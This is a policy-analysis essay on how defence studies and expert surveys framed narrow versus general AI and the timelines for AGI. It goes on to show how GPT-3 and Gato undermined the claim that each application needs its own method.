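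The lack of a clear path to general AI in 2020 was a fair reason to doubt that it would arrive within a year or two. It was much weaker evidence about the following twenty years, because researchers could find a path in that time, as they had with Go. Ilachinski reported that before AlphaGo's victory, most experts had expected a machine to need another 15 to 20 years to beat a highly ranked player. He also wrote that the pace of discovery in AI was "accelerating exponentially", but warned that deep learning might already have entered a period of diminishing returns. These two views of the trend imply quite different dates for general AI.

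Ilachinski's main concern was hype. He recalled a meeting at which two academics with no experience of military operations told senior officers that a method like the one behind Pluribus, a poker program, could easily be applied to military problems. Pluribus had beaten five professionals in 2019, and poker resembles war in that players must act on incomplete information. But a military version would need suitable data and a realistic model of operations, and neither was ready. Ilachinski also cited IBM's Watson as a warning. After Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM set up nearly 50 research partnerships to apply it to medicine, and by 2020 most had produced nothing that IBM could sell.

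The distinction between narrow and general AI was useful to buyers in this setting. Ilachinski recommended AI for focused tasks with plenty of data, such as predictive maintenance and the analysis of aerial imagery, and told officials to treat grander promises with heavy scepticism. He went beyond scope to make a claim about timing, and raised the possibility that general AI would never exist. But his scepticism concerned what the Pentagon should expect from products on offer. An official could accept all of it and still want a small team to study what general AI would mean for defence.

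### What CNAS meant by "general"

Scharre and Horowitz set the lowest standard for general AI of the definitions in the table. They called existing systems narrow because their expertise was "confined to a single domain", and described general AI as hypothetical systems that could apply expertise more broadly. An LLM that translates, summarises and writes computer code arguably meets this standard, but it clearly falls short of the Hague Centre's stricter definition. Two officials who had each read a different one of these studies could therefore agree about what an LLM can do and still disagree about whether general AI had arrived.

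The primer's illustration sets a much higher standard for general AI than its definition does. Scharre and Horowitz described a person who makes coffee, takes a phone call from work, then puts shoes on a toddler and gets her into the car. An LLM might manage the phone call but cannot do the physical tasks by itself, so a reader who remembered the example would still think of general AI as remote, though the definition might suggest otherwise.

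Scharre and Horowitz used "narrow" mainly as a warning to users. A system that outperforms people in one setting may do badly if the setting changes, which matters to an officer relying on it. They gave no date for general AI in their definition, and wrote that machines lacked general-purpose reasoning "at least for now". In the same chapter, they reported early evidence that researchers were starting to loosen this limit. DeepMind had trained a single system on 30 tasks in a simulated environment in February 2018, four months before the primer came out.

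In the primer, Scharre and Horowitz wrote that the AI revolution would take decades to unfold. They meant its effects on economies and armed forces, which they compared to those of industrialisation. Industrialisation changed which countries were powerful and what resources they fought over. Such changes could take decades even if general AI came early, and could happen without it. A hurried reader could easily mistake this forecast for another prediction that general AI was far away.

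Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote the preface. He named two fears about intelligent machines, that they will enslave people or kill them, and illustrated both with films, including *Metropolis*, *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. He did not argue that these outcomes were impossible, but wanted more hopeful visions to balance them. Still, readers can easily put aside a danger they meet only as the plot of a film, and the 2016 White House report had made a similar association. Work then listed the topics for a CNAS task force that he chaired with the computer scientist Andrew Moore: American leadership in research, the government's use of AI, safe and responsible uses, and defence against malicious ones. Each concerns what people do with AI, though the third could have included the control of general AI, which Work didn't mention.

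CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) explained why AI mattered so much by likening it to electricity or the combustion engine, and contrasted it with a particular weapon such as a nuclear device. The introduction to Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* likewise records wide agreement that AI is a "general-purpose enabling technology".

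"General-purpose" here describes the whole technology. Electric motors have uses in every industry, although any one motor usually drives one machine. In the same way, AI could be general-purpose while each AI program was narrow. With LLMs, the single model became general-purpose too. By then, officials had read for years that AI was both "general-purpose" and "narrow", and both words had been accurate, because the first referred to the technology and the second to individual programs.

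The comparison with electricity is also limited because electricity increases what people can do but doesn't make decisions, whereas Gubrud's 1997 definition of general AI was about machines that take over the thinking. Planners who prepare for something like electricity will think about adoption, supply and rivals' access, but they are less likely to ask what happens if machines do the planning.

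### RAND's choice not to define AI

Tarraf and colleagues left AI undefined for practical reasons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which ordered the study, contained five definitions, and the team found no agreement on a common one in 68 interviews in government and 34 in companies and universities. They instead assessed how well the Pentagon could build or buy, test and maintain a broad set of AI technologies.

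They sorted uses of AI into three overlapping groups based on how controlled the surroundings are, how much computing power and data are available, how fast events move, and what happens if the system fails.

- Enterprise AI includes the management of health records in a military hospital. The pace is slow and people can often put mistakes right.
- Mission-support AI includes Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone footage.
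- Operational AI is part of a weapon system that has to work against an enemy, at speed, when mistakes can kill people.

None of this depends on whether a system is narrow or general. An LLM that drafts letters for a military hospital belongs to the first group. The same model inside a weapon system belongs to the third and, by RAND's factors, needs far more testing. Tarraf and colleagues judged that existing methods of testing and verifying AI were nowhere near enough to ensure safety, and recommended that every funded AI project include money for this work. That advice applies to LLMs at least as much as to image classifiers. The study was never limited to narrow AI, so its scope did not need to change when LLMs appeared.

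The study still relied on an assumption about narrowness in one place. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that deep learning algorithms tend to be "highly specific" to the applications they were designed for. Based on the state of the technology at the time, they estimated that investments made in 2019 would lead to large-scale use in up to five years for enterprise AI, five to ten for most mission-support AI, and more than ten for most operational AI. Predicting military AI more than ten years ahead on that basis means assuming that its basic character will not change much in the meantime. If one model can be put to many uses, some applications may arrive sooner than RAND estimated, while testing them all could take longer.

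The short version of the study mentions neither general AI nor superintelligence. The team explained that advising the Pentagon on which technologies to pursue lay outside its mandate, so the omission reflects a choice of scope rather than a dismissal of either idea. At least one member had probably thought about the subject, since Edward Geist, who co-wrote the study, had written an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on whether AI would get smarter. De Spiegeleire and colleagues cited that article in 2017 when they warned that some problems in AI, such as long-term planning, might prove intractable. The shorter version of 2021 still left AI undefined, and RAND took up AGI as a subject of its own in its 2025 volume.

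### The definitions in use at the Pentagon

The definitions of AI that Ilachinski collected from across the American defence establishment depended little on whether a system was narrow. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. General AI would easily meet that definition. An official who wanted to exclude general AI had to say so separately, which helps explain why so many texts included a sentence about narrow AI.

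The Army AI task force's definition fits the usual scope claim especially badly. As Ilachinski lists it, the definition requires a system to teach itself and to "perform multiple tasks" by machine learning. Read literally, this excludes single-task image classifiers, which were among the main products the Pentagon was buying. It describes an LLM much better. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on weapons of mass destruction, described AI as systems that solve problems without explicit programming for the task and adapt to new situations. At least two parts of the Pentagon were already defining AI by its breadth or adaptability while outside advisers told them that AI was narrow.

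The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, criticised the five definitions in the 2019 act as unwieldy when taken together. It thought that limiting the definition to cognitive tasks might exclude repetitive physical work, and that emphasising human-like abilities could also be too restrictive. The board proposed to treat AI as a variety of information-processing techniques for performing "a goal-oriented task", together with the means to reason in pursuit of that task. It wanted wording to cover both older rule-based programs and newer ones that learn from data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University adopted this definition for a report on AI and national power (CSET, 2021). The definition doesn't specify how many tasks one system can do, so by itself it leaves open whether the report is limited to narrow AI.

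Some scholars doubted that a shared definition was necessary. The introduction to the Texas National Security Review roundtable discusses how far a debate about AI's effects on international security requires agreement on what AI is, and notes that the contributors disagreed about what the term covered. One of them traced AI methods back nearly seven decades. Scholars may be able to work without a shared definition, but an official who has to decide which products a testing rule covers needs one. In June 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) adopt a standard definition and consider updating it at least once a year.

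Ilachinski's first recommendation was that the Pentagon stop relying on simple, static definitions of AI and keep revising its idea of AI as new methods appeared. If officials had also applied this advice to the line between narrow and general AI, they would have had a reason to reconsider that line when LLMs came into use.

### A warning for the intelligence agencies

Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan took superintelligence more seriously than most American writers on security. In 2017 they wrote a 132-page study for the director of IARPA, the research unit of the American intelligence agencies. The study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, has the same title as the Congressional Research Service report. According to The Washington Times (2017), they wrote that under "speculative but plausible hypotheses," general AI, and especially superintelligence, was a potentially existential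 threat to humanity.

The White House report had also called such concerns speculative and concluded that they should have little impact on policy. Allen and Chan agreed that the hypotheses were speculative but thought them plausible enough to report to the head of an intelligence research agency. Intelligence work often deals with uncertain but potentially severe dangers, so uncertainty was little reason to leave the hypotheses out of a report for these readers.

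Allen and Chan also dealt with more immediate dangers. The Washington Times listed driverless car bombs, very fast cyber attack machines and swarms of small explosive drones among the weapons they foresaw, none of which needs general AI. Their study shows that writers could address both practical military questions and superintelligence.

Allen later joined the JAIC, and in April 2020 he produced a 20-page guide to AI for Pentagon officials. He told them it would cover everything the vast majority of the department's leaders needed to know. Ilachinski strongly disagreed, and complained that the guide gave less than a page to AI's limitations, technical challenges and ethical issues combined. Allen's opinion of superintelligence may not have changed between 2017 and 2020, but he was now writing a short introduction for people who had to use AI, and he had limited space for long-term dangers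 alongside the basics of how the technology works.

### The Netherlands and other allies

The Dutch defence ministry helped to fund the Hague Centre's study, but the study states that its views are the authors' alone. It is therefore weak evidence of what the ministry believed about superintelligence, though better evidence that an allied ministry was willing to pay for work that treated the subject as part of defence planning.

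De Spiegeleire and colleagues praised the ministry for first steps in the direction they favoured. Its research agenda for 2016 to 2020 had emphasised AI and work with outside partners, and in 2017 the defence minister and the chief of defence organised a conference entirely about the "ecosystem" idea. The ministry was moving down their grid, towards companies and other partners, but they did not credit it with any similar step to the right, towards general AI or superintelligence.

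Other American allies were promoting AI for economic reasons. Soon after AlphaGo, a program that could play only Go, beat Lee Sedol, South Korea responded by announcing plans to invest one trillion won (about $840 million) in its AI industry by 2020. The British government included £17 million for AI in its digital strategy of March 2017, after the consultancy Accenture estimated that AI could add some £654 billion to the British economy by 2035. Neither decision required a view on general AI, and nor did the Pentagon's plans to adopt existing products. The announcements are therefore no evidence that officials in Seoul or London had considered superintelligence and decided to ignore it.

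## The expert surveys behind "decades away"

The White House report cited no survey to support its consensus that general AI was at least decades away, and that report was the Congressional Research Service's only source for "many decades". Researchers had been polling specialists on the question since the early 1970s, so the claim can be compared with survey results. Policy documents that used these surveys usually gave one date, the median estimate of the year by which general AI had a 50% chance of arriving. The surveys also recorded how likely experts thought a much earlier arrival was, which a defence planner needs to know at least as much.

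### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported the survey that De Spiegeleire and colleagues used. They sent a short online questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which would have associated the survey with one camp, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and chose the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. Later surveys kept the term but set a harder standard for it.

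| Group | Replies | Median year for a 10% chance | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
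| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People at the AGI conferences, who had chosen to work on general intelligence, sent in 72 of the 170 replies and strongly influenced the overall date of 2040. The other groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Walsh (2017) made this criticism in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* and pointed out that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI.

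Opinions also varied much more widely than the medians suggest. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and the mean year for a 50 percent chance was 2081, four decades after the median. Seven people said the chance would never reach 50 percent, and 28 said it would never reach 90 percent. About half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance by 2022, six years after the White House report.

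Earlier audiences had been more doubtful. Müller and Bostrom published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never". Anyone who had judged expert opinion by that conference would have found "many decades" a fair or even slightly optimistic summary.

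### The machine-learning researchers of 2016

A larger survey was under way while the White House was preparing its report. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 to take part. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 responded between May and June 2016. The council published its report in October 2016 and could not have cited the survey results, which came out the following May.

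Grace and colleagues used the stricter meaning of HLMI, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of this within nine years, by 2025, and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, by 2061. Müller and Bostrom had asked only about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human, so one would expect their respondents to name earlier dates.

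The 10 percent figure is an average across researchers. Each researcher gave three points, which each paired a year with the chance of HLMI by that year. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The average would be 10 percent if ten researchers each saw a one-in-ten chance of HLMI within nine years, but also if one was certain it would arrive by then and the other nine were certain it wouldn't. The figure shows that early arrival had real support among researchers, but the typical researcher may have put the chance below 10 percent.

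Forecasts differed greatly depending on where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from an American university forecast even odds after 76 years, compared with 28 years for those with one from a Chinese university. Citations and seniority made no clear difference. An official in Washington who asked American-trained researchers in 2016 would mostly have heard dates in the second half of the century, which may partly explain why the council found a consensus. A ministry worried about competition with China had some reason to ask Chinese-trained researchers too, although many of the Asian respondents studied or worked outside Asia.

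Walsh put a similar question to a wider range of specialists and got similar answers. The median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers on the same measure.

### The chance within twenty years

John Holdren and Megan Smith had called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. The main HLMI result gives the chance at nine years and the year for even odds, but one can estimate the points between by drawing a curve through the two. A Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the time until a part fails, has the form

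F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by year t, λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The curve passes through 10 percent at 9 years if (9/λ)^k = −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and through 50 percent at 45 years if (45/λ)^k = −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 5^k = 6.58, so k is about 1.17 and λ about 62 years. Then:

- F(20) ≈ 0.24, or a 24 percent chance by 2036
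- F(30) ≈ 0.35, or a 35 percent chance by 2046

These figures are interpolations, and no researcher gave them as answers. Grace and colleagues averaged many individual curves of a different type, so their values for those years may differ somewhat. The choice of curve makes little difference, though, because a straight line between the same two points gives 22 and 33 percent.

A chance of about one in four is hard to describe as "very unlikely". It also matters for the long-lived equipment that De Spiegeleire and colleagues had in mind. If a navy had ordered a warship in 2016 to serve until 2046, the researchers' combined forecast implied about a one-in-three chance that machines would outdo people at every task before the ship retired. The navy might still have been right to build it, since it needed ships in the meantime and nobody knew what kind of vessel would suit a world with HLMI.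 But it could have left space and power for later changes, or avoided a design that depended on a large crew.

The wording in the body of the White House report is easier to defend as a claim about the midpoint of expert opinion. Even odds of general AI were 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 24 years away in Müller and Bostrom's, so an official could correctly have written that the median expert expected it in several decades. But the council's phrase "at least decades" leaves out the respondents who thought it might come sooner, and even those who gave 2061 as their midpoint thought it might well come earlier.

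### All tasks or all occupations

Holdren and Smith can also appeal to a different question in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 10 percent chance within 20 years, or by 2036, and a 50 percent chance within 122 years, or by 2138. Many people would call an event with a 10 percent chance very unlikely.

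Yet the two questions are about nearly the same thing. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and cutting tissue. If machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do the surgeon's job and every other job. The surveyed researchers nevertheless put the date of even odds 77 years later for occupations than for tasks. When the team repeated the survey in 2023, the gap was still about 70 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they did not know the reason.

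They suggested several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Some people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but of desk work when they read "task". Others may have forecast when employers would replace people, although the instructions told them to consider only whether machines could do the work. Respondents to the 2023 survey most often expected jobs in computing and mathematics, which include their own, to be among the last automated.

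Another change of wording had a smaller effect. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability ("in how many years will there be a 50 percent chance?"), and the other half estimated the probability within a given number of years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Both questions are about how the probability rises over time, but in 2023 the first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted both versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

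A government could therefore have taken "by 2061" or "by 2138" from the same researchers in the same summer. The definitions are also easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses the gap between tasks and occupations but applies Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI to Grace and colleagues' figures. If specialist reviewers can make that mistake, ministry staff would need to check the survey question to be sure what "experts expect AGI by" means.

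### How the forecasts moved

AI Impacts, the California research group that helped to run the 2016 survey, repeated it with nearly identical questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
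| December 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | 2098 |

For the first six years the midpoint for HLMI hardly moved. Grace (2022) first reported the second round's date as 2059, and later corrections to the data changed it to 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey of AI researchers in late 2019 also arrived at 2060. The same team resurveyed a small group of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

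The phrase "many decades" described these results well when Kelley Sayler repeated it for the Congressional Research Service in November 2019, because the researchers' midpoint was then about 40 years away.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the midpoint forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer, and the one for all occupations moved 48 years closer. Over the same period, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and other companies released similar systems. AI Impacts also drew its invitees from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers.

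Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds had 32 tasks in common. On average, researchers expected them only one year sooner in 2023, and the forecasts for 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their forecasts had less room to move. Still, the difference suggests that LLMs changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their estimates for individual tasks.

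The surveys worked poorly as a warning system because the forecasts did not change until researchers had seen the new systems, by which time the public had seen them too. The 2023 survey's results came out more than a year after ChatGPT. The delay was longer for the next round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

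### How far to trust the respondents

Only about 10 percent of the people invited in 2024 replied, and 15 percent in 2023. People with strong views may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how the team tried to limit this problem. The invitation did not mention risk, and the team paid people to take part. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. The team also compared people who replied with people who did not. Those with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and they expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecast earlier.

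A shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies may also have affected the results. Portfolio reported that the 2024 sample probably included too few of them, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. These people know most about unreleased systems, though they also have a financial interest in high expectations. Before 2023, the larger problem was that nobody, inside or outside the companies, had much of a record at this kind of prediction. Forecasting is a different skill from AI research, and Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that experts in a long study of political forecasts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

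A few of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked. The researchers expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. Their forecast that machines would translate as well as people by 2024 was roughly right for common languages and ordinary text. Two examples do not establish a general bias, but both concern language, the area in which LLMs appeared, and in the clearer case the researchers expected progress to take longer than it did.

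A survey can establish what a group of researchers believed at a given time and how much they disagreed, which is enough to test a claim such as "experts generally agree". Even a large, carefully sampled survey cannot establish when general AI will arrive, because the respondents do not know. Grace wrote that the forecasts "should be treated as rough estimates", but she defended asking for them because a government that decides how fast to act on AI is already relying on somebody's guess about the future.

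### What researchers expected after HLMI

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions once HLMI existed. The median estimates were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within 30 years. The most-cited authors gave lower medians of 5 and 50 percent. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 whether AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years after HLMI, the median probability was again 10 percent. Few researchers expected Good's intelligence explosion to follow quickly, but many thought superintelligence was likely within a generation of HLMI.

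The surveys also bear on the priority claim. JASON had written that most computer scientists considered warnings of an existential threat at best uninformed. In the 2016 survey, however, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on reducing the risks of AI a higher priority, and 12 percent wanted a lower one. Researchers could well have thought Elon Musk's language careless and still taken the danger seriously.

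According to Portfolio, the median respondent in 2024 put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. It is hard to know how much thought lies behind these estimates. The 2023 median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that a few committed activists produced the result, but it also means that many respondents were giving a first impression.

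Most researchers also did not put this danger first. In the 2024 round, 83 percent thought that the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also described a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. These results fit the council's weaker conclusion, that such fears should not be the main driver of policy, better than its stronger one, that they should have little impact.

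### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. That assumption makes the date earlier than it would otherwise be. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half that, or 40 percent. An official could still write in 2026 that the median expert on this panel expected general AI in a little over two decades.

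Some of the panel's answers are also easy to misread. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events best matched a "rapid" scenario, and their average estimate was 23 percent. The institute changed its wording after readers objected.

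The panel's shorter-term forecasts will be easier to check. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In April 2026 the best model could handle tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028. The institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert probably underestimates progress. The heads of the leading AI companies expect much more progress, as Portfolio noted, but they have a commercial interest in the technology.

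A much smaller poll gave very different results. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Twenty-two percent said that AGI already existed, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. Yet 52 percent of the group thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition covers far less than every task, and someone who has watched an LLM translate, program and draft reports could reasonably think that it qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to imagine a system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the different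 definitions explain some of the gap between "already here" and 2050.

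## Experiments on whether one system could do many tasks

In footnote 12 of its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council had given a technical reason for the "broad chasm": the "apparent need to develop specific methods for each Narrow AI application". Experiments could test this reason, whereas surveys could only collect opinions about when general AI would arrive. The reason would no longer hold if one trained system could do many different tasks without a new method for each.

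The footnote described the AI of 2016 well. The council explained in the same report that a practitioner began by splitting a set of past data into a training set and a test set. She chose a model, which the council compared to a box with adjustable knobs, and an objective function, a formula that scores how well a given setting of the knobs fits the training data. Training was the search for a setting with a high score. She then ran the model on the test data to see whether it worked on new cases.

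These choices limited the finished model to one task. A classifier of aerial photographs could not translate a sentence, because it could not accept text as input. When the council wrote that a trained model should "generalize", it meant that a truck detector should recognise trucks that were not in its training data. In the footnote, it used the same word for moving to a new kind of task, which this way of building models did not attempt.

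### Training on text of every kind

Language models offered a way around the problem, because predicting the next word of a text draws on almost every subject. The text already contains the next word, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use a large part of the public internet. Kearns (2026) pointed out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that such text records the results of human thinking, including arguments, calculations and historical facts. A model needs some geography to predict the word after "The capital of Mongolia is", and some arithmetic to predict the last line of a worked sum.

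The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, came from a narrow application. Researchers introduced it for machine translation in 2017, the year after the White House report. It allows many of the calculations in training to run in parallel, which made very large networks practical.

At first, developers still needed separate data for each task. They took a language model that had already learned from general text (pretraining) and adjusted its parameters, the internal numbers set by training, on labelled examples of the task they wanted (fine-tuning). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) states that fine-tuning typically took thousands or tens of thousands of examples per task. Developers could use the same network design for different tasks, but they had to fine-tune for each one, so a developer who wanted ten tasks usually ended up with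 ten versions of the model.

Prompting removes the fine-tuning step. The user describes the task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) showed that prompting could work, though not well. OpenAI trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text. It correctly answered only 4 percent of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had asked a search engine. It did better on CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, scoring 55 out of 100, but the best fine-tuned systems scored more than 35 points higher. Most surprisingly, GPT-2 could translate a little between English and French, even though OpenAI had filtered the training text to keep only English and about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

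Brown and colleagues tested whether a larger model would close the gap. They trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and gave each the same tests under three conditions, without fine-tuning. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only an instruction. In the one-shot condition, it also received one worked example, and in the few-shot condition, as many as would fit in its input, usually 10 to 100.

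The results for factual questions show what this method could and could not do in May 2020. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction only | 64.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3, one example | 68.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, many examples | 71.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| Best fine-tuned model working from memory | 60.5 | 44.7 | 36.6 |
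| Fine-tuned model that could search documents | 68.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

GPT-3, a general model with no task-specific training, beat systems fine-tuned for TriviaQA, including one that could look up the answers. It was well behind the fine-tuned systems on Natural Questions, and it did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. A buyer who needed a system for only one of these tasks would often still have done better with a specialised one.

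Larger models gained more from examples. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with the number of parameters than zero-shot scores did. GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to pick up tasks from a few examples, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, records their surprise that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. Nobody had designed a new method for each task, which the council had thought necessary.

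One objection is that GPT-3's training text, which came largely from the internet, might have included the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They concluded that the effect was small for most tests, and marked or withheld the results they doubted. They also wrote new tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text, and GPT-3 had some success at them. These included unscrambling words, adding three-digit numbers and using an invented word correctly after reading one definition.

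Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples or recognised one it had already picked up in training. The answer makes little difference to footnote 12, because in either case nobody had to build a separate method. It matters more for general AI, since a system that can only recognise familiar tasks will fail at a new one.

### One model, three requests

Suppose a logistics officer types "The bridge is closed", its French translation, and then "The road is open" into a large language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Because the text so far pairs an English sentence with its French translation, "La route est ouverte" is a much more likely continuation than another English sentence.

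She then clears the screen and asks for a line of code that converts nautical miles to kilometres. Text that follows such a request is usually code, and the model produces a line that multiplies the distance by 1.852. Finally, she pastes in a report that a convoy left at 06:00 and drove for three hours, and asks when it arrived. The model answers 09:00.

With the 2016 approach, her ministry would have needed a translation program trained on pairs of sentences, a question-answering program trained on passages with questions, and a third program to write code. Here the same parameters did all three jobs, and she changed only the text she typed.

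Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on translation and question answering but not on programming. Later developers routinely published scores for all three. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 19 models with published results on the same five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

### Games and robots

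Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, extended the approach beyond text to games, pictures and a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato as a single network trained on 604 tasks, of which 596 involved controlling something and eight were collections of text or images with text. The network had 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to control a robot in real time.

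The team turned all the data into sequences of numbers. Each piece of a word and each button press on a game controller became an integer, and each picture became a row of small squares. The forces in a robot's joints could take any value, so the team rounded each force to one of 1,024 levels. Gato then learned to predict the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. To play a game, it received a recorded demonstration and the current screen, predicted a button press, and then received the new screen.

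Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and scored it on a scale where 0 was the result of random actions and 100 that of an expert program. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, but the specialised programs that had supplied its Atari data played better.

Those specialised programs are the main reason to be careful about using Gato as evidence against footnote 12. Almost all of its control data came from expert programs trained by other methods, often one for each task, so somebody had to develop the skills before Gato could learn them. Gato was also performing tasks from its training, whereas GPT-3 was tested partly on tasks that its developers had invented for the purpose. The experiment showed that one set of parameters could store hundreds of skills, many of them unrelated and some of them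 physical, but not that specialised methods were no longer needed.

### Whether abilities rise together

A model that can attempt many tasks may still be a bundle of separate skills. Researchers have examined this with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. Its basic equation is

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's test scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities called factors, L gives the strength of the link between each ability and each test, and e is whatever the abilities do not explain. If every test needed a skill of its own, scores on one would reveal little about scores on another, and a short list of factors would explain the results badly. In 2016 hardly anyone could have done such a study, because few models could take more than one of the tests.

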